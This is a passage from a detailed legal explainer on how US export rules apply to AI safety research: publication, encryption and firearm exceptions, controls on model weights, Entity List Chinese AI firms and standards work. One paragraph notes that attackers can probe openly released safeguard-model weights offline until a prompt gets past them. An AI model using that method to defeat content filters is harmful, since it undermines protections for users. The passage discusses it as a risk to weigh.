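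Many university export guides were based on the Supplement, and people still cite it. BIS removed it in the 2016 rule, saying that answers about particular situations belong in website guidance. Thirty commenters objected. Some said the answers were legally binding in the Supplement and would carry less weight on a website, where BIS could more easily change its interpretation without a formal rule. BIS replied that no commenter had identified a substantive provision missing from the new text, and it promised to put all of the Supplement's content into frequently asked questions (FAQs) on its site.

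BIS kept only part of that promise. The FAQs dated 1 September 2016 repeat many of the old answers, some almost word for word. They leave out the $15,000 manual, the answers about library material sold at a profit, an answer about electronic bulletin boards (an early kind of online forum), and the entire section on software. The change in the rule explains why the price answers are missing, but other omissions leave gaps. For example, BIS used to state that if a program's source code was public, the machine-readable version compiled from it was public too. The 2016 FAQs contain no general statement saying this.

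The Supplement was never as strong as its defenders implied. BIS described it in the regulations as "only illustrative", warned that different facts could lead to different answers, and excluded most controlled encryption software from it. It now shows how BIS once read its rules, but it is not current law. The 2016 FAQs remain BIS's stated view. Its *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* page still listed them in August 2026, with a disclaimer that the information creates no enforceable rights. A researcher who followed a clear answer in the FAQs would have a good reply to a charge of knowingly breaking the rules, but she could not hold BIS to that answer if it changed its view.

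### Four cases

A paper on arXiv counts as published because anyone can download it without an account and forward it. If a paper is withdrawn, arXiv normally keeps the earlier versions available, so the question of whether a deleted work still counts as published rarely comes up.

Code in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, also counts as published. This is true even if the code has no open-source licence, because its developers have then kept only their copyright. A licence that bans commercial use restricts what people do with the code but still lets them pass it on. A term forbidding them to give the code to particular companies would restrict dissemination, and would put the code's exclusion from the export rules in doubt.

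Making a repository public publishes only what is in it, which is less than people tend to assume. An evaluation program often downloads its test questions from somewhere else. If those questions are behind a password, they are still subject to the EAR even though the public code is not. If a Chinese engineer asks about a bug on the repository's public discussion page and the American developer answers there, the answer is published too. The same answer in a private message is unpublished and needs its own analysis.

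**A repository open only to approved users.** This is the hardest of the four cases because BIS has no FAQ on it. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* guidance warns that posting something on the internet doesn't automatically make it public, and that restrictions on access or further dissemination can matter. If anyone who enters a name and an email address gets in automatically, the sign-up resembles the desk at a public library, and the material is probably published as long as the terms allow sharing. If staff read each request and turn some people away, the owner is choosing recipients, and the public doesn't have access.

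BIS lets organisers of open conferences select attendees for their technical competence. Some owners of gated repositories would cite this to justify screening users, but applying it to a website is risky because BIS was addressing gatherings. Many gated repositories don't count as published anyway, because users must promise not to redistribute the files.

Safety teams often have good reasons to restrict access to a dataset, but a dataset that would be outside the EAR on an open page counts as unpublished when access is restricted. A team that approves accounts by hand should therefore check whether an applicant is a listed firm.

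**A public paper with a withheld appendix.** Only the paper counts as published. BIS's FAQs on fundamental research cover a similar case, in which an investigator decides for security reasons to leave some methods or results out of a publication, and only the omitted part becomes subject to the EAR. BIS adds that the decision to withhold may create a licence requirement for later exports but doesn't turn earlier lawful exports into violations.

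The test applies to each piece of information, not to the file as a whole. If the appendix contains 200 prompts, 150 of which the team copied from a public dataset, those 150 are still published. The other 50 are not, and neither is an explanation of why the team chose them. A sentence such as "details available on request" does not publish an appendix unless the authors will send it to anyone who asks and let them share it.

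### The exception for encryption

Encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, has its own rule. Control list entry 5D002 covers the more tightly controlled kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items* rule, section 742.15, requires a licence to export this kind anywhere except Canada, although a broad licence exception authorises most exports. Publishing the source code takes it out of the EAR only if the code also meets the conditions in section 742.15(b). It can meet them even if the developer charges royalties on commercial products that others build with it.

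Until March 2021, developers had to email the government the web address of any public encryption source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended that requirement for most code in its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) rule, and it expected notices about public encryption software to fall by 80%.

The duty still applies to "non-standard cryptography". According to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, from the law firm Wiley, this generally means proprietary or unpublished cryptographic functions, including algorithms. The developer must email BIS and an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade with the code's internet address or a copy of the code. A developer who sent the address must email again if the code moves, but not each time she updates it. A developer who sent a copy must send a new one whenever the cryptography changes.

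As of June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* page still described public encryption source code as not subject to the EAR once the developer has sent the email, and did not mention that most developers no longer need to send it. The regulation takes precedence over the web page.

Compiled encryption software is not subject to the EAR if its source code is public and meets the same conditions. A free app whose source code is not public can also be outside the EAR, but only if it qualifies as a mass-market product and the developer first classifies it properly, which may involve a report or a request to BIS.

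These rules don't apply to most AI safety tools. The control list covers cryptography that keeps data confidential, but not functions such as authenticating users, signing files and checking them for changes. A program that asks a model questions and scores the replies is not encryption software, and neither is one that computes a digital fingerprint of a model to show that the developer deployed the version testers examined.

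A tool designed to keep information secret during a test is more likely to fall under 5D002. For example, a program could fall under 5D002 if it encrypts an outside evaluator's questions and a company's model while the test runs, so that neither side has to reveal its material. If the program relies on standard, published cryptography and its source code is public, it is outside the EAR and the researchers don't have to send a notice. If they invented their own encryption scheme, they should send the email, which is easier than arguing that they had already published the scheme in a paper.

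An evaluation company's closed product doesn't count as published just because it uses a public encryption library. BIS says a product that incorporates or calls open-source encryption code is a new item, which its maker must assess as a whole.

### The exception for firearm files

The other exception covers software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, that someone has posted online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. These files remain subject to the EAR even though anyone can download them. BIS added the exception in January 2020, but a court injunction that March kept certain firearm technology and software from moving to BIS's control. BIS announced the transfer in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), after another court had vacated the injunction.

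This exception could affect an AI safety team that stores a working gun file as an example of an answer a model should refuse to give. Posting the file with the rest of the test data would not remove it from export control. The exception does not cover a written description of how the test works, because the description is not ready for insertion into a machine.

The clause matters more as a precedent. BIS kept a category of public files under control by amending section 734.7, and it could try the same with a category of AI software. It might not have to give advance notice or take public comment first, because BIS noted when it changed the encryption rules in 2021 that the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from both requirements. An "is-informed" letter like the one Anthropic received would not be enough, because such letters can cover only items subject to the EAR. The main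 legal obstacle to a new exception would probably be the First Amendment.

### Whether source code is speech

Two lawsuits over encryption came close to answering that question. Daniel Bernstein was a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. The State Department, which then controlled encryption, told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved these controls to the Commerce Department (Hecker, *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations*, 1999), so the case became a challenge to the EAR.

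In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a government veto on speech before it is made, which American courts rarely allow. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no adequate safeguards, such as prompt review by a judge. It stressed that it was not deciding that all software is expressive. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to make a computer do something.

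Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley*, in April 2000, the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court added that the government may still regulate what code does, and that courts should uphold such a rule if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without applying that test to the encryption rules, because the rules had changed while the appeal was pending.

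The change came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, loosened its controls on encryption code. The bureau's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control* explains that it did so partly to take account of open-source development. By then the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn the *Bernstein* opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. They never did, and a trial judge dismissed the case in 2003. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, although its reasoning can still persuade a court.

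*Junger* binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but it leaves the government a clear defence, which BIS already uses in its encryption rule. Section 742.15 states that the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", and not for any informational value. A rule that continued to control AI evaluation code after publication could include a similar statement, perhaps that the code can help a developer train a model to attack computers. A court would then have to decide whether the danger was real and whether the rule restricted too much harmless speech. Neither case dealt with model weights, which people can't read the way they read source code.

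On this theory, the government would find it much harder to defend requiring a licence to publish an ordinary safety paper than the program that goes with it, since a paper in English doesn't run on a computer. BIS has accepted a version of that distinction for decades. Under notes it kept in 2016, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, while the same code in electronic form can be.

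## Openly released model weights

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run or retrain it without asking the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and usually sells access to the model over the internet.

An open release gives a Chinese company much more than a paper does, because the company gets a working product. But the only published US control on weights, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, did not apply to open releases.

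### What 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) dealt mostly with chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more "operations", meaning individual calculations such as multiplications. The letter E marks an entry for technology, so BIS classified weights as technology rather than software. This classification did not affect open releases, because section 734.7 covers both technology and software.

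BIS used the number of training operations to estimate a model's ability, since it found general agreement that more computation makes a model of a given design perform better. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because controlling less heavily trained models would have achieved little. Copies of those models were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

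Exporters needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, and BIS would presume that applications for China should be denied. A licence exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, if they met security conditions and the weights did not go to China or another embargoed country. BIS was this strict because weights are easy to copy, and a terrorist group that obtained them once could have the model's full abilities permanently. The rule also applied to closed weights that foreign companies trained using advanced chips made with American technology. It added no restrictions on using a closed model through an app or an API.

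BIS excluded weights that were "published" as defined in section 734.7. Its reasons depended on the state of the field in January 2025. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had private improvements to their methods. It also concluded that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". It named small independent groups that need the weights to study model safety and defences against cyberattacks among those who benefit.

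A second exclusion covered closed models less powerful than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a weaker model when a stronger one was freely available. A closed model needed no licence under 4E091 if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks.

Each better open model could therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule controlled, and the text did not require the open model to be American. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which US government evaluators judged "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time, according to the National Law Review. If BIS had been enforcing 4E091, that release would have helped determine which American closed models needed a licence.

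### How the rule treated a fine-tuned model

Developers often fine-tune open models, which means training them further on their own data. BIS excluded the resulting models too, even if developers kept the weights private, up to a limit on the additional training. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. BIS's explanation at the front of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself would have prevailed.

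What the 25 percent is measured against is unclear, because the entry has two notes numbered 2. One defines operations as all those used in initial and later training, which suggests 25 percent of the model's total. The other contains the test for matching the best open model, which suggests 25 percent of the number of operations calculated under that test.

Suppose a company starts from an open model with 500 billion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Under the formula BIS gave for a simple network, each piece of data takes two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to correct the weights, for a total of 6 × weights × data. For this model, that is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 operations. Suppose also that this is the best open model available and that matching it would take the same number of operations. The company then fine-tunes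 it privately, and the result depends on how much data it adds.

| Added data | Added operations | Total operations | Limit, if 25% of the total | Limit, if 25% of the matching figure | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 2.63 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 9 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.17 × 10^26 | 2.93 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Depends on the reading |
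| 14 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^25 | 1.32 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

All three models exceed 10^26 operations in total, so without the exclusion the company would have needed a licence to export any of them. In the last column of limits, the fixed figure applies because it is higher than 25 percent of 9 × 10^25, which is 2.25 × 10^25. The company could also have avoided the calculation by publishing its weights, whatever the total.

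Another rule could change the first row. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the generating model was closed, the developer had to count that model's training as well. In the first row, the added data accounts for about 14 percent of the total. If the company generated all of it with a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the total would triple, and the additional training would probably exceed the limit as well. The company could have avoided this by publishing the generated data.

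4E091 was aimed at a handful of very large models, so few safety teams would have had to do this calculation. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

### Foreign employees

BIS waived the new licence requirement for deemed exports to people employed by companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States or one of the 18 allied places. A Chinese engineer at a San Francisco laboratory could have worked with the covered weights there, but the laboratory would still have needed a licence to send the weights to an office in Shanghai. A visiting researcher employed by a Beijing university would not have qualified for the waiver.

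The waiver applied only to the requirement created for 4E091, so restrictions on other grounds, such as the anti-terrorism controls on Iran and North Korea, remained. Still, the waiver was much less restrictive than the June 2026 order on Anthropic's closed models, which covered the company's own foreign employees.

### How the control ended

Two days before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the export controls, which Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes as the first ever on AI model weights. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Commerce Department said the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according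 to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

That headline was premature, because a promise not to enforce a regulation doesn't repeal it, and 4E091 stayed on the control list for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear during this time whether parts of the Diffusion Rule that restated earlier BIS guidance were still valid. The regulations still imposed a licence requirement on developers of large closed models, though the responsible agency had said it would not enforce it.

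The repeal came in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November 2026. In the rule, BIS noted that the Diffusion Rule had never been enforced. Holland & Knight report that the new rule removed 4E091 along with the provision on foreign-made weights and the related licence exception. Under a recent executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", so searching the new documents for "AI model weights" can miss relevant passages.

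An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS is accepting comments on this one until 19 January 2027, so its details could change. Most of the rule concerns chips, and the law firms' summaries mention no replacement for the control on weights.

### What controls on weights remain

Published weights are outside the EAR, so even a listed firm can download them without an EAR licence. They were also outside the EAR throughout the life of the Diffusion Rule.

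Unpublished weights in the United States are subject to the EAR. With 4E091 gone, the control list has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models, so they will usually be EAR99. A specialised model's weights might still fall under another entry if they amount to controlled technology for a listed item. The usual limits on recipients and uses also apply, and BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did with Anthropic.

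A Chinese company can still lawfully download an open model without a licence, but the November rule may make it harder to rent the many chips needed to run or retrain a large one. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold "notably low".

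A passage in BIS's explanation of the rule could worry developers who release open models. According to Holland & Knight, it says the data-centre control extends to non-Chinese customers who train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A European laboratory might rent computing power in Malaysia, train a model and post the weights, which Chinese companies would then download. The laboratory has a good argument that posting weights publicly isn't providing them to a Chinese company. BIS's wording doesn't rule out the other reading, though any licence requirement would apply to the chips, not the weights.

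### Licences, forms and excluded regions

BIS did not specify in the Diffusion Rule which releases count as open. It used the existing definition of "published" and contrasted weights that everyone can get with weights held only by the developer, partners it has negotiated with and anyone who has stolen them. Many releases fall between these because the weights are on a public website, but the developer attaches a licence, asks users to fill in a form or refuses permission in certain regions. It is unsettled whether such weights are available "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination", as the definition requires.

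OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence for open-source software. Anyone may copy the weights, change them, sell products based on them and pass them on, provided they include the licence and certain notices. These conditions don't stop anyone from sharing the weights, so the weights are published on any reasonable reading.

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 3.2, a family of models it released in September 2024. Users may distribute the weights if they pass on the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". An attached policy bans some uses, including weapons development and military work. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the models need separate permission, which Meta can refuse. For the models that handle images as well as text, Meta grants no rights to people living in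 the European Union or companies based there.

The bans on certain uses shouldn't prevent the weights from counting as published, because they don't stop a user from forwarding the files. The other two terms are harder to reconcile with publication, because they look like restrictions on who can have the weights. Without Meta's agreement, a Chinese company as large as Tencent appears to have no right to use the models, and a small firm in Paris appears to have no right to use the image models.

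The better argument is that Meta has only kept part of its copyright, and BIS does not count keeping copyright as a restriction. Someone in the excluded group has the same legal rights to Llama as everyone has to public code with no open-source licence. Meta's position would be weaker if it made users promise not to give the weights to Europeans, because that promise would work like a confidentiality agreement.

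A term that forbids users to send an open model to any listed firm could bring the weights back within the EAR, because it restricts dissemination. A developer might add such a term out of caution, to show respect for the export rules, but it would then need a licence to send the weights to a listed firm. A term that tells users to obey applicable export laws is safer, since those laws don't restrict published weights.

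When Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access to the weights. Meta approved applicants case by case, and its terms limited them to non-commercial research. Because Meta chose who received the weights, they were not available to the public. Someone posted them online within about a week, but as with other leaked files, it's unclear whether that counted as publishing them.

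An automatic click-through form is less likely to keep model weights from counting as published. Blocking downloads from Chinese internet addresses doesn't clearly do so either, since books in an Ohio public library count as published even though they are hard to reach from Beijing.

If a developer's licence permits redistribution, a user who got the weights through an access form can lawfully post them on an open page. The weights are then available to anyone without restriction, so the form on the developer's own page shouldn't matter.

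### Open safeguard models

A safeguard model reads what users ask another AI system, or what that system answers, and flags dangerous content. It may be more useful to a small developer than a paper about how to build one, because it is ready to install. Its export status depends on the same questions about its licence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has the Apache licence, so a Chinese company can download it, adapt it and build it into a product without an EAR licence. Meta's Llama Guard models have custom terms like those for Llama 3.2, so their export status is a little less certain.

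The exclusion covers only the weights as released. For example, an American company might fine-tune an open safeguard model to catch Chinese slang for buying drugs and send the new weights only to one app maker in Shenzhen. Those weights are unpublished, so the company needs a licence if the app maker is a listed firm. The same rule applies to private notes on which threshold blocks the most dangerous requests with the fewest false alarms.

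Posting a safeguard model's weights creates a safety risk. Attackers can try thousands of prompts on their own computers until they find one that gets through, and then use it on a live product. A team can reduce this risk by approving users individually. Its weights will then probably be subject to the EAR, but the team may still think this worthwhile.

### Whether open weights should stay uncontrolled

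BIS based its exclusion on facts that have changed. In January 2025 it could say that open models were clearly weaker than the best closed ones. By July 2026, US government evaluators had judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American closed model released about six months earlier, according to the National Law Review. If the best open models now reach the level that worried BIS in closed ones, its argument about permanent access applies to them too. A terrorist group can download an open model, but it can get a closed one only if someone steals or diverts it.

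A company with a very powerful closed model needed a licence to send the model to even one Chinese customer, and BIS would presumably have refused it. Under the exclusion, the same company could lawfully publish the weights, making them available to every company in China. The commercial value of the weights would have discouraged publication, except for a developer that wanted users more than revenue or expected to profit from selling services around a free model.

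BIS's argument about foreign availability is stronger now that Chinese companies release some of the most capable open models. A ban on comparable American releases would mostly deprive American and allied researchers of models to study. It would deny Chinese companies a useful model only if the American one was substantially better than what they already had. A control limited to such models would be easier to defend than a general one, although someone would have to measure the difference before each release.

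US policy currently favours open release. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release them. It also described open models as having geostrategic value, because businesses and researchers worldwide may adopt them as standards. The November 2026 rule fits that policy, since it removed the control on closed weights without adding one on open weights.

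## What changes when a Chinese firm is on the Entity List

BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer that uses the name Z.ai abroad, to the Entity List in January 2025. An American can still email Zhipu a published safety paper, but needs a licence from BIS to send it an unpublished program for testing models, and will probably not get one.

### What a listing requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* (section 744.11) requires exporters to get a licence for any item subject to the EAR when a listed firm is a party to the transaction, "to the extent specified on the Entity List". BIS could limit an entry to certain goods, but Zhipu's entry covers all items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 software and know-how.

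Section 744.11 doesn't apply to published papers, because they are not subject to the EAR. For an unpublished evaluation program, it also rules out licence exceptions (standing permissions to export without applying for an individual licence) unless the firm's entry allows them.

Each entry states how BIS will review applications. Zhipu's has a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it a reason not to. BIS uses a gentler, case-by-case review for other items, such as some foreign-made telecoms items below the 5G level that go to certain listed firms.

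The licence requirement also applies when the listed firm is a buyer, intermediary or end user rather than the direct recipient. An American therefore needs a licence to send the program to an unlisted consultancy in Shanghai if the consultancy will run it for Zhipu.

A listing restricts exports to a firm, but not what Americans receive from it. An American evaluator can download Zhipu's open weights, test them in California and publish what she finds. She has to be more careful with private feedback. A score alone is unlikely to count as technology, but an explanation of how to retrain the model to fix a failure probably does, and sending that to Zhipu would require a licence.

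A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations are listed. It must have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. According to the Federal Register (2025), the committee adds organisations by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. A listed firm can ask in writing to be removed.

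### Which Chinese AI organisations are listed

The table covers organisations that American safety researchers are likely to encounter. BIS can change an entry by publishing a rule, so anyone planning a transfer should check the current list.

| Organisation | Date of listing | Reason BIS gave | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 16 May 2019 | Alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran | No removal known |
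| SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek | 9 October 2019 | Role in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang | No removal known |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 16 January 2025 | Advancing China's military modernisation through AI research | No removal known |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 25 March 2025 | Developing large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes | No removal known |
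| DeepSeek | None known | None published | Unlisted in June 2026, though a committee had approved its listing |
| Alibaba | None known for the parent company | None published | Singapore subsidiary listed on 23 November 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | None known | None published | No listing known |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None known | None published | No listing known |

DeepSeek is the most awkward case for a compliance officer. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that an interagency committee approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, but that the administration held back that listing and more than 100 others while trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. An American company would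 need a licence if it knew its own files would go to military intelligence. The official's general accusation doesn't prove that the company knows this, but it would be hard to ignore.

An Alibaba subsidiary is on the Entity List, but its listing does not extend to the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models. The Commerce Department listed the subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, in November 2026, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that BIS cited a risk of diverting advanced computing products but did not describe any specific violation by Apex. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

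A listed firm may also use a brand name that its entry leaves out. BIS's January 2025 entry for Zhipu's main company includes the aliases "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" but not "Z.ai", the name an American is most likely to see on its models, so a search for that name alone could miss the listing.

### Zhipu after Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework defining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that threshold. They also agreed to work towards sharing information.

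Less than eight months later, BIS listed Zhipu's main company and nine related ones. In a one-sentence published explanation, BIS said the companies advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It did not name a military project or customer.

In a statement translated by Geopolitechs (2025), Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and that the listing would not materially affect its business, because it had its own core technology. It also said it would keep taking part in global AI work to the highest safety standards. Zhipu had an obvious reason to reassure its customers, but its release of the highly rated GLM-5.2 model 17 months after the listing supports part of its claim.

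In December 2024, an American company that had signed the Seoul commitments could ordinarily have sent Zhipu, another signatory, an unpublished EAR99 test without a licence. By February 2025, it needed one because of the listing. The listing didn't cancel Zhipu's own commitments, which are voluntary, or stop American companies from publishing the safety frameworks they had promised.

MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would probably affect cooperation and business confidence. It is hard to confirm that any particular safety exchange ended, because companies seldom announce that they have cancelled a call on legal advice.

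### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

BAAI mattered to safety researchers mainly because it brought people together. Few other places gave foreign safety researchers access to so many Chinese developers at once. At its 2023 conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke by video link and called for cooperation with China on AI safety. In March 2024, BAAI helped host a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for senior Chinese and Western scientists. The participants proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A photograph published by The Wire China shows the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and two other Chinese AI companies in a discussion at BAAI's conference that June.

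BIS listed BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology in March 2025. A review committee had judged that they developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. BAAI said it was "shocked" that the United States would list a private non-profit research institution, and asked for the decision to be withdrawn.

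The Wire China reported that listing BAAI would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. This is plausible, because BAAI organises meetings and needs people to be willing to attend. But it held its annual conference again in June 2025, and the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke there about the risks of AI agents. An American could have given the same public talk without a licence.

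Huawei is also an example of safety work continuing with a listed firm. Its staff contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a public report on research priorities, alongside people from OpenAI and Anthropic, about seven years after BIS listed the company. Writing a public report is among the easiest kinds of cooperation to reconcile with a listing, so this is weaker evidence about whether anyone still exchanges unpublished methods.

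### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

The Entity List does not cover a listed company's legally separate foreign subsidiaries unless BIS names them too. This rule makes screening simple, because an exporter only has to check names, but it also makes listings easy to work around. TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* reports that Intel and IBM resumed business with subsidiaries of the Chinese server maker Inspur soon after BIS listed the parent in 2023. BIS listed six of the subsidiaries in March 2025.

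On 30 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule, which extended licence requirements to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule under a trade agreement with China. Its notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026.

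The Affiliates Rule is still suspended in December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that BIS extended the suspension to match the trade truce, in which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare earth mineral exports. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), BIS has not changed the rule's substance, and the rule will take effect again when the suspension expires unless BIS acts.

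If the 50% rule returns, exporters will have to add up the stakes of different listed owners. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed parties with 30 and 20 percent, which together reach the threshold. So if Zhipu owned 35 percent of a Beijing start-up and Huawei owned 15 percent, an American would need a licence to send the start-up an unpublished test. If Zhipu owned 45 percent and controlled the board, with no other listed owner, the start-up would not be covered automatically, because the rule is based on ownership rather than control.

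The restrictions pass only from owners to the companies they own, so Apex's listing would not extend to Alibaba even if the rule were in force.

During the suspension, an American laboratory can ordinarily send EAR99 material to an unlisted Zhipu subsidiary without a licence, but only if the subsidiary isn't receiving it on its parent's behalf. This can be hard to establish when the two companies share engineers and servers. BIS can also tell an exporter by letter that a company is acting as a front for a listed firm and that exports to it need a licence.

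### The exception for standards work

Apart from publication, standards work is the main way to share technical material with a listed firm without a licence. Engineers from competing firms write common technical rules together, and many of their drafts and test results are unpublished. When BIS listed Huawei in 2019, American engineers were working with its staff on 5G standards.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024), some American companies stopped sharing information in standards groups because listed firms were taking part, and the groups began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation warned that, unless BIS broadened what its rules allowed, its lawyers would not let it attend any meeting where a listed firm might be present.

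BIS first issued a temporary licence for work with Huawei, then replaced it with a limited rule in June 2020. In September 2022 it authorised releases to other listed firms, but only those whose entries relied solely on section 744.11. By then BIS had been using other sections more often, and more than 400 organisations added since June 2020 had entries that cited at least one of them.

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed qualifying standards work from the EAR, so a participant no longer has to check which section a listed firm's entry cites. Its *Patents and standards-related activity*, section 734.10, sets two main conditions. The technology or software must be EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or on a short list of other permitted items, mostly related to encryption. The standard must also be already published, or the participants must intend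 to publish it.

Many AI safety standards should qualify for the standards exception. BIS defines a standard as a document that provides, "for common and repeated use", rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes. A public specification for testing whether a model deceives its operator would meet that definition. The exception also covers conformity assessment, or checking whether a product meets a standard. An American could therefore share an unpublished EAR99 scoring program with a Zhipu engineer while their working group compared ways of running the test. The exception can still apply after the standard is published, when companies are putting it into practice.

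It would not cover everything the same two engineers might discuss. If the Zhipu engineer asked for help retraining a model to pass the test, the American could argue that she was helping him implement the standard. But she would be advising him on the development of one company's product, and BIS could reasonably say that the standard was an excuse.

Several commenters wanted BIS to cover general discussions of industry trends and emerging issues, but the definition it adopted doesn't mention them. This matters for incident reports. One organisation had complained that the earlier rule made it miss time-sensitive information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. If members of an AI standards group want to warn each other about a dangerous failure, membership alone doesn't exempt the technical details. They have a much stronger case for an exemption if they are using the incident to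 write a reporting standard that they plan to publish.

The exception also doesn't cover a private group of AI companies that chooses its members and forbids them to share the final document, because that document would not be a published standard. BIS accepts membership fees as long as any interested member of the public could pay and join. A test whose answer key contains controlled information about a pathogen usually fails the first condition, even if the standard is meant to be public.

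### The Treasury and Pentagon lists

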